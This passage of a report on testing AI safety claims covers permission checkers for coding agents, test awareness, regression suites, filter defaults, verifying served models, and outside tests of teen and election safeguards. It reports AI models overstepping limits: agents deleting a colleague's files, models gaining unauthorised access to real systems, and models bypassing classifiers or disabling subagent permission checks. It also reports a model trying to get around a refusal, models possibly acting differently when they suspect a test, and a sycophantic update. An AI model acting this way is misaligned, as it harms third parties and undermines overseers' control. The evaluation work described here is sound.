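None of the checkers blocked out-of-scope actions significantly more often than permitted ones. Codex and Qwen Code blocked a slightly larger share of permitted actions than of out-of-scope ones.

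Of the 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke only rules that were never available to the checkers, because those rules appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent's tools had returned. In one task, for example, the user asked the agent to delete old experiment files for a range of tickets. The reference answer permitted deleting only the user's own files, but the request didn't mention ownership. The agent tried to delete a colleague's files, and the checker approved.

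The researchers then added the missing rule to each request and sent the same recorded actions to the checkers again.

| Product | Missed, original request | Missed, rule stated | Wrongly blocked, original request | Wrongly blocked, rule stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

Claude Code's misses fell from 16 to 2 out of 24. McNemar's test applies because the actions were the same. If 14 decisions changed for the better and none for the worse, a result this one-sided would occur by chance about once in 8,000 times.

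It is largely fair to say that the original 54% to 93% measures the benchmark more than the checkers, since the checkers couldn't apply a rule they hadn't been given, and the benchmark's designers left the requests ambiguous on purpose. But users leave things out too, and a checker can block an action when authorisation is unclear. Anthropic instructs its classifier to treat anything the agent chooses on its own as unauthorised until the user says otherwise, and gives an agent's guess about which job to cancel as an example of something to block. By that standard, at least some of the approvals were mistakes even though the checkers lacked the rule. Anthropic found a related weakness when it reviewed its classifier's misses. The classifier had usually identified the danger but was wrong about whether the user's words covered the action.

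Stating the rule didn't remove every error. When a command cancels a job by its number, the checker may need earlier tool output to identify the job's owner. Across ten model settings tested with the same procedure, adding tool output after the rules were explicit reduced the overall miss rate from 9% to 2%. Claude Code's classifier doesn't read tool output, because injected instructions arrive through it, and Anthropic found that adding the output together with the agent's own messages made the classifier worse on its test set. Codex's checker often identified an action as unauthorised but approved it anyway because the likely damage was small.

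The miss rate alone can make a malfunctioning checker look like an improvement. When Yang and colleagues replaced Claude Code's checker, Claude Sonnet 5, with the stronger Claude Opus 5.5, misses (actions it wrongly allowed) fell from 10 of 24 to 1. But Opus had refused all 197 requests that reached the second stage, and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. On a separate set of 224 permitted actions, wrongful blocks rose from 23 to 134.

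The Claude Code figure is also uncertain. Three rounds of decisions on the same 24 actions produced 13, 10 and 16 misses. The researchers tested the classifier that Claude Code runs from the user's computer, so the results may differ where Anthropic's servers review the actions. Anthropic's 17% came from different actions and an older classifier model, which matters when comparing it with the 54%.

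The result for the user depends on the agent as well as the checker. Out-of-scope changes remained at the end of 13 of Claude Code's 128 tasks, 54 of Codex's and 24 of Qwen Code's. When the agents themselves received the explicit rules and started again, none proposed an out-of-scope action in 128 tasks each. That supports an estimate that each product, given complete rules, would propose out-of-scope actions in less than about 2.3% of similar tasks, but users who write their own rules will probably leave some out.

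An agent's reaction to a block matters too. OpenAI tested this for Codex's checker and found that Sol tried to get around a refusal in 5% of runs at maximum reasoning effort, while Astra never did. OpenAI cautions that a test with no failures doesn't prove the model will respect every restriction elsewhere.

### Test awareness

All of these rates come from tests, and a model may behave differently if it suspects it is being tested. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates AI models, reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. An alignment evaluation tests whether a model behaves as its developers intend when it has an opportunity not to.

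Let a be the share of sessions in which the model suspects a test, r₁ its failure rate in those sessions and r₀ its failure rate in the rest. The overall rate is

r = a r₁ + (1 − a) r₀

Suppose the model raises the possibility of a test in 96% of test runs (a = 96%). The result then almost entirely reflects r₁, the failure rate in those runs. In ordinary use a is probably much lower, so r₀, the failure rate when the model doesn't raise the possibility, matters more. If a tester gets 300 clean runs, only about 12 of them provide evidence about r₀, and 12 clean runs rule out only failure rates above 22%. Normally, 300 clean runs support a failure rate below 1%, but that figure applies to ordinary use only if r₀ and r₁ are similar, and the test provides very little evidence that they are.

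The 96% doesn't show that they differ. A model can consider the possibility of a test and dismiss it, or behave well for the same reasons whether or not it is being tested. A low percentage wouldn't show that they are the same either, because a model may not write down everything that influences it.

A model that suspects it is being tested can also behave worse. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during cybersecurity evaluations. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. A model that believes it is in a simulation may take risks it would avoid in ordinary use, so the measured failure rate may be higher than the true one.

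Tests can have real consequences even when the testers intend the model to have internet access. In a UK AISI cybersecurity test that allowed such access, Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The testers had also switched off the safeguards that Anthropic applies to generally available models, so the 21% failure rate applies to a configuration that ordinary customers don't have.

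A model's awareness that it may be in a test can also distort comparisons between modes. If the chat prompts look like ordinary messages but the agent tasks are set in an obviously artificial office, the agent mode may seem safer only because the model was more likely to recognise the test. Testers should record how often the model mentions a possible test in each mode and report it beside the failure rate. They can also build tests from real tasks, as OpenAI did in its simulation of internal coding work, though OpenAI notes that its employees' tasks differ from its customers'.

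Monitoring real use avoids much of the problem and can detect failures too rare for a test to catch. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 worked around safety classifiers or broken permission hooks, or started subagents with permission checks disabled, in fewer than 0.01% of the internal completions it monitored. To support a rate below 0.01% by testing, a company would need 30,000 runs without a failure in every mode. But monitoring finds only the failures it is able to detect, and only in the records it covers. Anthropic's first search for the cybersecurity incidents covered about 141,000 transcripts and missed one of the four cases because it left out a set of transcripts in which the model also had internet access. A company that monitors real use should also log the mode, surface and version of each session, because an average across all sessions doesn't show which mode is worst.

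## Keeping guarantees true from version to version

A failure rate describes the version tested, and the company may replace that version within days. A regression suite is a stored set of tests that a company reruns on each new version to find properties the product has lost.

### What goes into a suite and what blocks a release

A safety regression suite needs at least one test for every claim in the documentation and one for every past failure, run in the configuration where the failure occurred. For the hypothetical assistant whose documentation says it will ask before deleting files, the tests would include a plain request to delete a file and the clean-up script that removed forty files without a confirmation prompt. Both would also run in the editor extension, where the prompt disappeared in version 4.2. The tester should add other scripts that delete files, since a developer could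 make the first script pass without fixing the cause.

A new model, system prompt, classifier, harness or default can break a guarantee, so any of these changes is a reason to retest. Tests of enforced rules take little enough time and compute to run after every change. Tests of model behaviour take more, so it helps to record which layers each claim relies on and rerun its tests when one of those layers changes.

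Before seeing any test results, the company should decide which ones would block a release. For an enforced rule, one unexplained failure is enough to block it. For model-dependent behaviour, the release should wait if the data can't rule out a failure rate above the promised one, or if the rate has risen by more than an agreed margin.

Programmers often rerun a test that passes only sometimes and accept a pass on any attempt. With three attempts, a test that fails in 30% of runs will pass 97% of the time. For an enforced rule, an intermittent failure is itself a fault, perhaps one of timing, as when managed settings arrived while Claude Code was still starting. For model-dependent behaviour, the suite should run each test many times and store the failure rate.

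### A failure rate that triples

Suppose a model gives a harmful answer to 2 in 1,000 requests about self-harm, and the next version to 6 in 1,000. Over a million such requests, harmful answers would rise from about 2,000 to about 6,000. The suite sends 1,000 prompts to each version.

If a company blocks a release when more than 1% of answers fail, the new version will pass about 96% of the time. Comparing the two versions works better, but not by much. Suppose the suite finds 2 failures in the old version and 6 in the new one. If nothing had changed, each of the eight failures would be equally likely to come from either version, and six or more would come from the new one 14% of the time. A company that blocks releases only when this probability is below 5% would let the new version through. Over repeated tests, it would block the worse version only about a quarter of the time.

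Using the same prompts for both versions still doesn't make the change statistically significant. In the best case, the two old failures recur and four more prompts start to fail. Four changes in the same direction have a 1 in 16 (6.25%) chance of arising by luck, which is above the limit. Detecting the change 80% of the time with separate prompts takes about 3,100 prompts per version.

Testing in two stages takes fewer prompts. If earlier runs have established the old rate of 2 in 1,000, the company can order a larger test whenever the new version fails four or more of its 1,000 prompts. This catches the tripled rate about 85% of the time, but it also triggers a needless second test for about 14% of unchanged claims. A second test with 5,000 fresh prompts would produce about 30 failures at the tripled rate and about 10 at the old one, making the two rates easy to tell apart.

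Comparing each version only with the one before it can also miss a gradual rise in failures. A failure rate that rises by a fifth with each release will nearly triple in six releases, but no single increase is likely to trigger an alarm. The suite should therefore compare each new version with a fixed older one as well.

### Gemini's filters, from on to off

Customers can miss even deliberate changes in safety behaviour. Google's Gemini API has adjustable filters for categories such as harassment, hate speech, sexually explicit content and dangerous content. In a July 2024 version of its *Safety settings* page, Google described the default for every category as blocking content with a medium or high probability of being unsafe. The page now lists the default for any filter the developer hasn't set as "Off for Gemini 2.5 and later models".

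Google changed its filter defaults in stages. In September 2024, the programmer Simon Willison quoted Google's announcement that filters "will not be applied by default" for the models it released that day. By November 2025, a Google page listed the default as "Block none" for newer stable models and "Block some" for the others, although another paragraph on the same page still described medium-risk content as blocked by default.

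A developer who had never set a threshold could therefore lose the filters by changing only the name of the model. Google's reason for the new default is "the model's inherent safety", so developers now rely on what the model was trained to refuse. The newer models may well refuse most of what the old filters caught. A developer can check this by sending the same harmful prompts to the old and new models, with the filters left at their defaults.

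Some protections always stay on, but Google's pages describe them differently. The *Safety settings* page states that the Gemini API always blocks content that endangers child safety. Google Cloud's *Safety and content filters* lists two filters that customers can't turn off, one for child sexual abuse material and one for personally identifiable information. *Understand and configure safety settings*, from Google's app-building platform Firebase, names child exploitation, cyberattacks and dangerous weapons. A tester should write a separate claim for each service, and shouldn't assume that Google Cloud's filter for personal data also exists in the plain Gemini API.

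The same threshold can also have different effects on different surfaces. The Gemini API blocks content according to how likely it is to be unsafe, regardless of severity. Google Cloud's version uses both probability and severity by default, but only probability when a customer sets the filters in its web console. The Google Cloud page is also inconsistent about the default threshold. It gives `OFF` for Gemini 2.5 Flash and later models, but its instructions for one way of sending requests still list medium-and-above blocking. A tester can check which default applies by sending a request with no safety settings, because Google Cloud returns no safety ratings when the filters are off.

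Google Cloud doesn't update the adjustable filters for a model it has already released, but may change them for the next one. A developer posting as ChrisMICDUP on Google Cloud's forum found that the same code and message received different safety ratings from versions 001 and 002 of Gemini 1.5 Pro. Developers therefore need to retest the filters with each new model, even if they set every threshold themselves.

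A new version can also block content it should allow. In May 2025, according to Techzine's *Google’s new AI model harms victim support*, the Australian developer Jack Darcy found that a new preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro blocked accounts of sexual violence that his settings allowed. His software helps victims turn their accounts into reports for legal use, and some users got stuck partway through an intake interview. Google confirmed it knew of the problem but hadn't explained it when Techzine published the article. A test suite with only harmful prompts would have missed this fault, so test suites need permitted prompts as well.

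### The sycophancy update that passed its tests

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main ChatGPT model, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company saw by 27 April that something was wrong, changed the system prompt that night and began restoring the earlier version the next day.

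The update had passed OpenAI's checks. Its stored evaluations "generally looked good", and a small group of users who tried the model liked it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reaction. The safety evaluations that could block a release mostly covered malicious users and high-stakes subjects such as suicide. OpenAI also measured hallucination and deception, but mainly to track progress.

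None of the release tests measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's Model Spec explicitly discouraged it. A rule of one test per claim would have required a sycophancy test. OpenAI doesn't report how the update would have scored, so we don't know whether such a test would have stopped the release.

User approval was an unsuitable measure for the trial, since people may like an answer because it flatters them. OpenAI had also started using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward in training, and believes this probably amplified the problem. A trial that measures user approval is a poor way to detect that training has given that approval too much weight.

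The update combined several changes, including better use of memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI initially assessed that together they may have made the model more sycophantic. Passing results for the separate changes were therefore not evidence of how the combined model would behave.

OpenAI responded by adding sycophancy tests to its release process. It also committed to treating problems with hallucination, deception, reliability or personality as possible reasons to block a release, even when the only evidence is a tester's judgement. It planned to let volunteers try some updates early and to announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations.

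### Faults outside the model

Anthropic has published postmortems on two groups of faults that made Claude's answers worse. The postmortems concerned quality rather than safety, but the faults were in parts of the product that also affect safety behaviour.

InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) covers the first group, from August and early September 2025. According to the status notice quoted in Willison's *Anthropic status* (2025), one bug affected a small percentage of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 from 5 August to 4 September, with more affected in the last week. Another affected some requests to Sonnet 4 and Haiku 3.5 for ten days. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) describes a bug that prevented Claude from choosing its most likely next words, so Thai or Chinese characters appeared in answers to English prompts.

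Anthropic was serving Claude through its own API, Amazon and Google, on several kinds of hardware, so a test on one route could miss a fault on another. As late as 12 September, the company added Opus 3 to the affected models listed in its incident record, *Model output quality* (2025). *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) commits Anthropic to more sensitive evaluations, to running them continuously on the systems that serve customers, and to faster debugging tools.

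The second group, in spring 2026, came from changes to Claude Code and related products. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* explains, for each one, why testing didn't prevent it.

| Change | In effect | Why testing didn't prevent the problem |
|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | Tests showed slightly worse results, which Anthropic accepted in return for speed |
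| Older reasoning deleted when a user resumed an idle session | 26 March to 10 April | A bug repeated the deletion at every turn, and two unrelated experiments made it hard to reproduce |
| System prompt instruction to keep answers short | 16 to 20 April | The first set of evaluations showed no decline, but a later, broader set showed a 3% drop |

The API had none of these problems, so testing the same Claude models through it would not have revealed them. The bug in idle sessions passed code reviews, automated tests and trial use by Anthropic's staff, some of whom were using builds that customers didn't have.

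Anthropic now wants more of its staff to use the exact public version of Claude Code. It promised to run a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and to keep removing lines one at a time to measure their effect. It will also add a waiting period and a gradual release for changes that could make Claude less capable. Anthropic didn't mention changes that could make Claude less safe in that last commitment, though the same precautions would suit them.

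### Knowing which version is running

A tester can't compare two versions without knowing which version produced each result. Some model names are aliases, which the company can point at a new model. OpenAI's `chat-latest` follows the newest model in ChatGPT, and OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) records that it moved to a new model on 6 August, 7 October and 24 November. Google Cloud has aliases that switch to each new stable Gemini model automatically. A test result for an alias needs a date, because the alias may point to a different model the next day.

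Other names refer to a fixed snapshot. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* states that a name such as `claude-opus-5` always refers to the same weights, and that any update gets a new name. But Anthropic reserves the right to change the request router, the safety classifiers and the logic that selects words, and warns that such changes occasionally alter behaviour. A fixed name is therefore good evidence that the model's own refusals have not changed, but much weaker evidence that a guarantee relying on a classifier still holds.

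OpenAI has also changed models' results without changing their names. On 25 September 2026, it fixed a bug that had made GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna worse at understanding images, and advised developers who use images to rerun their evaluations. Because there was no new version number, developers who weren't reading the changelog could have missed the fix.

Even a model name with a date in it doesn't always refer to the same model. In *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview 03-25 discontinue plan*, a thread on Google's developer forum, a user reports that Google had silently redirected requests for the March 2025 preview to the May one, except on Vertex, its cloud service. If so, two developers using the same model name could have been testing different models.

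### Testing whether an API still serves the same model

When the name isn't enough, a tester can compare the answers. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, collect answers to the same prompts from a trusted copy of a model and from an API, and test whether both could come from the same distribution. They measure how alike two answers are by counting the positions at which they have the same token (a word or part of one). If k(y, y′) is that count, P the trusted copy and Q the API, the distance for one prompt is

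E[k(y, y′)], both from P + E[k(y, y′)], both from Q − 2 E[k(y, y′)], one from each

where E means the average. Suppose two answers from the trusted copy match at 20 positions on average, as do two from the API, but an answer from each matches at only 14. The distance is 20 + 20 − 28 = 12. If the API served the same model, it would be close to zero. To find out how large a distance chance could produce, the tester shuffles the answers between the two groups many times and recalculates it.

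Using 25 prompts and ten answers to each, the test detected a median of 77.4% of simulated changes, such as compressing the weights or watermarking the text. Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models in summer 2024, for less than $1 each. The test flagged eleven as different from Meta's released weights. At a 5% false-positive rate, it would flag one or two of 31 faithful services by chance, so most of the eleven differences were probably real.

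A difference in wording doesn't make a service less safe. Outsiders have no trusted copy of a closed model such as Claude, but they can compare an API's current answers with its earlier ones. This comparison can reveal a change, but not which version the company intended to serve.

Karvonen and colleagues get much stronger evidence from each answer by also controlling the randomness. Simply rerunning a prompt isn't reliable, because tiny rounding differences accumulate. In one experiment they cite, a model gave 80 different answers in 1,000 runs of the same prompt, even with random choice turned off. Their method uses the way many systems pick the next token. The model gives each possible token i a score ℓᵢ, the software adds a random number gᵢ multiplied by a temperature T, and the token with the highest total wins. A verifier who has the same model and the same random seed can recalculate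 those totals and measure

δ = (ℓₐ + T gₐ) − (ℓ_b + T g_b)

where a is the token the verifier would have chosen and b is the one the provider returned. If they chose the same token, δ is zero, and this happened for more than 98% of tokens from honest providers. Averaged over 300 tokens, δ separated models with weights compressed to 4 bits from uncompressed ones almost perfectly. Smaller changes were harder to detect when the verifier and provider used different hardware.

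The method requires the weights, so outsiders can use it on open-weight models but not closed ones. If they don't have a shared seed, they can set the temperature to zero to remove the randomness.

Cryptography can remove the need to trust the provider's word. With a zero-knowledge proof, a provider can prove that an answer came from a particular set of weights without revealing those weights. For now, the method is too slow to be practical. One system that Karvonen and colleagues describe needs about 2,646 seconds per token for a model with 7 billion parameters, or roughly two months for an answer of 2,000 tokens.

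Hardware attestation has much less overhead. As software loads, a security chip computes its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the software changes. The chip then signs the hash with a key installed by the manufacturer. The customer checks the signature and compares the hash with the hash of a tested version. The connection also has to be tied to the attested machine, or the provider could attest one machine and answer from another.

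| Evidence | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed model name | Which weights the company promises to serve | Whether it does, and any change to classifiers or routing |
| Two-sample test | That two sets of answers probably come from different systems | The cause of a difference, and small differences |
| Replay with a shared seed | That answers fit the specified weights and settings, apart from rounding | Answers that nobody checked |
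| Zero-knowledge proof | That the specified computation produced this answer | Filters and tools outside that computation |
| Hardware attestation | That a genuine chip recorded this software as it loaded | Settings the software fetches later, and flaws in the hardware |

These methods help a tester decide whether last month's safety results still apply, but none of them can establish that a model refuses harmful requests. An attested copy of Claude Code could still behave differently after Anthropic changed a feature flag, unless the attestation also covered the flags.

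### When tests stop being informative

A test suite can lose its value even if nobody changes it. If test prompts leak into training data, a model can learn the right answers to those prompts without getting better at similar ones. Prompts that caused past failures are especially likely to end up in training data, because developers want to train on them to fix the problem. If developers then use the same prompts as regression tests, they test little more than whether the model has memorized the answers.

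The company can keep some prompts private and compare the failure rates on the private and published sets. If the model does much better on the published prompts and the two sets were originally equally hard, leakage is a likely explanation. Rewording old prompts also helps, as long as someone checks that the request hasn't changed. An outside tester who sends private prompts to a company's API reveals them to the company, which may train on them unless the contract forbids it.

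A test suite can also become saturated, meaning that every version passes every prompt. The suite can then no longer distinguish a good model from a better one. It can still catch a new version that fails an easy prompt, but a model could become much worse at handling difficult requests and still pass every test. Adding cases that current models handle badly keeps the suite hard, but failure rates on a changing set of prompts aren't comparable across versions. A company therefore needs a fixed set for comparing versions and a changing set for finding new failures. It should keep the tests of enforced rules even if they have passed for years, because it has promised that those rules will always hold.

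Monitoring real use can reveal problems that nobody thought to test for. OpenAI recognised the sycophancy problem within two days of the full release, partly from user feedback, and Anthropic says users' reports helped it find the faults of spring 2026. Those reports were hard to interpret at first because each change affected different users at different times and the complaints looked like normal variation. OpenAI also checks agents' work with GPT-6 Astra for signs of misalignment in supported API requests, and a check can stop a conversation for review.

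A gradual release makes monitoring more useful because the company can compare the new version with the old one while some users still have it. In the self-harm example, the company needs about 3,100 relevant requests on each version to have a good chance of detecting the tripled rate. If one conversation in 1,000 contains such a request, the company needs about 3.1 million conversations on each version, and the new one may give perhaps 19 harmful answers before the company notices. A large company can collect that many conversations quickly, but a small one may not get them before its next release.

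## Tests by outsiders and the question of which configuration they tested

A company that monitors a gradual release knows which version and settings each user has. Outside testers have only the accounts they create, and often have to guess which protections are on. When they publish bad results, the company may reply that they tested the wrong configuration. OpenAI said this in 2026 about tests of parental alerts in ChatGPT, and Anthropic said it about tests of Claude's answers to voters.

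### What OpenAI promised teenagers

In *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (18 August 2026), OpenAI promised "stronger built-in safety protections" for users aged 13 to 17. Parents who had linked their account to a teenager's would get alerts in "limited high-risk situations", which OpenAI was expanding to include eating disorders. Families could schedule Study Hours, when Study mode would be "on by default" and would guide students through a problem instead of solving it. ChatGPT would also remind teenagers to take breaks and would not imply that it has feelings.

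Common Sense Media, the nonprofit that had earlier compared chatbots in short and long conversations, was already testing ChatGPT on teen accounts, so it could send the same prompts before and after the launch. Its *ChatGPT for Teens*, published on 7 October, covers more than 4,000 prompts. The testers sent about half between 13 July and 17 August, and the rest between 25 August and 28 September.

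ChatGPT for Teens is a collection of settings, prompts, classifiers and interface features that OpenAI switches on for teen accounts. Because OpenAI introduced it gradually, the testers first confirmed that their accounts had it. In the first testing period they used accounts on the paid Plus plan. Some were registered to 13-year-olds and linked to a parent, and others were registered to 17-year-olds and not linked. In the second period they added free accounts, other teenage ages and a few accounts registered to 19-year-olds. They generally kept the default settings, with memory, web search and the sensitive-content filter on.

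### No alerts on new accounts, four on older ones

To find out what triggers a parental alert, the testers created more than a dozen free accounts with no chat history and linked each to a parent. They then posed as four teenagers in crisis: one suicidal, one self-harming and two with eating disorders. The conversations lasted from under five minutes to an hour and were explicit from the first few exchanges. OpenAI aims to send alerts within an hour, but no parent account received one.

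Alerts did arrive during two much longer sets of tests, each on an account registered to a 13-year-old.

| | New accounts | Long test before launch | Long test after launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan | Free | Plus | Plus |
| Duration | Up to an hour each | Several weeks | Several weeks |
| Prompts | Explicit crisis conversations | 990, of which 541 warranted a crisis resource | 450, of which 251 warranted a crisis resource |
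| Alerts | 0 | 2, arriving three hours and three days after the first crisis message | 2, each within an hour of testing on the subject |

The 251 serious prompts led to two alerts. A parent doesn't need an alert for every message, so OpenAI didn't necessarily miss the other 249. But neither alert gave the time of the conversation, and no more came as the testers continued with the same subjects.

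Common Sense Media concludes that alerts seem to depend on an account's history of sensitive conversations rather than on how serious a message is. The results fit that explanation, but the accounts also differed in other ways. All four alerts came from paid accounts, while the test that produced none used only free ones. The accounts that produced alerts had also been linked for longer and had sent hundreds of crisis messages, which gave OpenAI's systems and reviewers more chances to react. Testing the effect of history would require accounts that differ only in their history.

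### The dispute over newly linked accounts

Common Sense Media showed OpenAI a draft before publication. OpenAI then disclosed that accounts must be linked for about three hours before a parent can receive alerts. According to ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026), the company argued that "the bulk of their testing" may have finished before parental controls were fully active, which would make the findings inaccurate. In *Not safe for kids*, Fried (2026) reports a narrower objection, that much of the alert testing took place before the accounts had finished linking.

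The narrower version is more convincing, because the wait could explain the silence on new accounts but not the results from accounts that the testers used for weeks.

The testers checked their records and found that some of the new accounts had been linked for less than three hours and others for longer. Fowler (2026), writing for the testers in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts*, adds that alerts also failed "well beyond that window". The assessment doesn't give the number of accounts in each group, and the strength of the evidence depends on it. If alerts were active on 13 accounts and none arrived, the testers can rule out an alert rate above 21% for such conversations, at 95% confidence. With six active accounts the limit is 39%, and with three it is 63%. Even with three, the result would be evidence against a system that is supposed to catch most explicit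 disclosures, but the system might still catch half of them.

Either side could have settled the matter. Before publishing, the testers could have repeated the conversations on accounts that had been linked for a full day. OpenAI could have released figures on how often its alerts work once linking is complete.

The testers could not have learned about the wait from OpenAI's help page, *Parental controls in ChatGPT*. At the beginning of August, the page described alerts as enabled by default when a parent and teenager link their accounts, and mentioned no delay. OpenAI has since added that it "may take up to a few hours" before it can send alerts. The documentation therefore appeared to cover new accounts during the test, and OpenAI excluded their first few hours afterwards. The change is useful to parents, some of whom will link accounts because they are worried that evening.

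OpenAI announced its eating-disorder alerts on 18 August, but they only went live on 10 September, so test conversations about eating disorders before then could not have triggered them. Common Sense Media found that the company hadn't told parents when the new features became available.

### Study Hours, homework reminders and age prediction

A parent could schedule Study Hours, but a teenager could take a chat out of Study mode without changing any setting. ChatGPT then completed every assignment the testers gave it. OpenAI confirmed to Fried that this was intentional and said it chose a flexible design after consulting education experts and teenagers.

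The documentation supports OpenAI here. "On by default" describes a starting point, and the testers acknowledge that the help page accurately described Study Hours as a choice of when new chats start in Study mode. The setting worked as documented, though it guarantees less than a parent might assume from seeing it listed among parental controls. Quiet Hours comes with a stronger guarantee, that it blocks access altogether. In the tests it did so except when the teenager changed a setting on the device, and that exception contradicts the documentation.

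The homework reminders show why it matters what a tester counts as a pass. OpenAI had promised that the reminders would detect attempts to shortcut an assignment and "redirect" teenagers to Study mode. With Study mode off, the reminder appeared in 91% of runs, so a tester who checked only for the reminder would have recorded a success. But ChatGPT completed the assignment in all 80 runs, up from about 80% of runs before the launch.

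OpenAI also promised to place users in the teen version automatically if its system estimated that they were under 18. Over seven days, testers sent about 1,000 prompts from accounts registered to 19-year-olds. They mentioned middle school and puberty and repeatedly said they were 13. ChatGPT acknowledged the age, but the accounts never changed to the teen version. OpenAI told Fried that it deliberately relies on several signals and can take up to two weeks, with some added protections in the meantime.

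A seven-day test can't show that a process has failed if the process may take fourteen days. But OpenAI's announcement also promises the teen version to people who "state their age is between 13 and 17". OpenAI probably meant the age they give when they sign up, although a parent could easily take it to include a child who tells ChatGPT directly.

### Protections that held and crisis replies that changed

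ChatGPT refused every prompt for romantic or sexual roleplay, before and after the launch. It generally withheld self-harm methods and plans for restrictive eating, and clinicians judged much of its advice sound. It was less reliable with violent roleplay, which OpenAI's rules for under-18s prohibit even when it isn't graphic. In one example, ChatGPT declined to play a scene and then played it in the next sentence.

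For the tests of crisis support, three child and adolescent psychiatrists decided in advance that 201 of 390 mental health prompts warranted a crisis resource. The table gives the share of replies to those 201 prompts that included each kind of help.

| Reply included | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| A crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| A specific medical or mental health professional | 68% | 58% |
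| A general medical resource | 46% | 37% |
| Any of these three | 77% | 74% |
| Encouragement to talk to a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |

The fall from 77% to 74% could easily be chance. If the replies were independent, a fall as large as the one in mentions of hotlines would happen by chance only about one time in 40. The replies may not be independent, because the testers sent many prompts from the same accounts with memory on. Mentions of hotlines fell most for depression, from 63% to 3%. For suicide and self-harm, they fell from 88% to 77%.

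OpenAI disputes this result too. It told Fried that its own, larger data showed an increase in hotline resources displayed to users under 18 during the period. Both findings could be true, because the testers sent a fixed set of prompts, while the number of hotlines OpenAI displays would rise if more teenagers raised these subjects, even if ChatGPT became less likely to mention a hotline in any one reply. More referrals aren't always better. ChatGPT gave a crisis resource in response to 27 of 30 prompts about ADHD, though the psychiatrists said none of them warranted one.

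Common Sense Media acknowledges that the comparison can't separate the effect of teen mode from the effect of changes to the underlying model between July and September. OpenAI's `chat-latest` alias moved to a new model on 6 August, so even the answers from before the launch may come from two models. The testers didn't cover voice mode, image generation, group chats or ChatGPT's style and tone settings. They used only accounts based in the San Francisco Bay Area and didn't calculate how often their raters agreed.

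Common Sense Media also receives funding from OpenAI and other technology companies, including some whose products it evaluates, ABC News reports. The group says it has full editorial independence. If the money had influenced the assessment, the result would probably have been milder than "Unacceptable Risk", the worst of the group's five ratings. That rating depends partly on the group's judgement of how severe and how likely each harm is, so the counts are better evidence of whether OpenAI kept its promises.

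### Voting information from the API and the website

The argument about configurations had already come up in election testing. In early 2024, AI experts and election officials rated several models' answers to voters' questions. According to Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?*, most testers on each panel judged about half the answers inaccurate. Meta's Llama 2, for example, wrongly answered that voters in California could vote by text message.

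Companies objected that the testers had used APIs rather than the consumer products. Meta called the findings "meaningless" for that reason, the Associated Press (2024) reported. Proof News then tested the consumer versions. Meta's objection was fair for people who use its own chatbot, but other companies build products on the same models, and their customers may get answers closer to those the testers saw.

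Anthropic gave a similar reply in November 2026. The firm Dewey Square Group had tested seven chatbots for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) reports that in October, 13.9% of answers about voting logistics were wrong or outdated, and 5.9% of answers contained errors that could mislead a voter, for instance about a deadline. Claude's answers were wrong or outdated one time in three, compared with one in four for Microsoft's Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT.

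Anthropic responded that part of the test had used the API, so some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive (McQue, 2026, *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, NPR). This is plausible because Claude's consumer system prompt doesn't apply to the API and developers have to turn on web search themselves. In its own election tests, Anthropic found that two of its models searched the web for 92% and 95% of questions about the midterms. Without a search, Claude relies on training data that may be older than the deadline a user asks about.

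But the nonprofit said it had obtained comparable results on Claude's website. If so, the API can't explain most of the errors. The strength of this evidence depends on what "comparable" means and how many questions the testers repeated. With 100 questions on each, error rates of 33% on the API and 23% on the website would not be statistically different, even though the website would be making noticeably fewer errors.

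The website matters more to most voters. On Election Day, more than 5% of US conversations on Claude.ai were about elections or voting, according to Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026). The figure was about 0.51% in the one-week sample described in Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026).

A safeguard such as web search may be inadequate even when it is active. For *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides*, published in the *Washington Post*, Schaul and Duncan (2026) asked six chatbots for guides to the races at addresses in every US county. Many of the errors in the more than 3,000 guides came from websites the chatbots cited, and some of those sites appeared to contain AI-written mistakes. A test that counted web searches would have missed those errors.

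Products also change while outsiders are testing them. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* announced on 20 October that official information about deadlines and polling places was now available directly in ChatGPT, so answers collected during October may come from both before and after this improvement. Earlier in the year, States United's *AI and Elections* recorded that Google AI switched from written summaries to lists of links partway through a study, around 2 February, especially for questions about elections. The study's explanation for the switch apparently came from the chatbot itself, which is weak evidence because a model usually has no information about why a company changed its product.

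### A protocol for testing from outside

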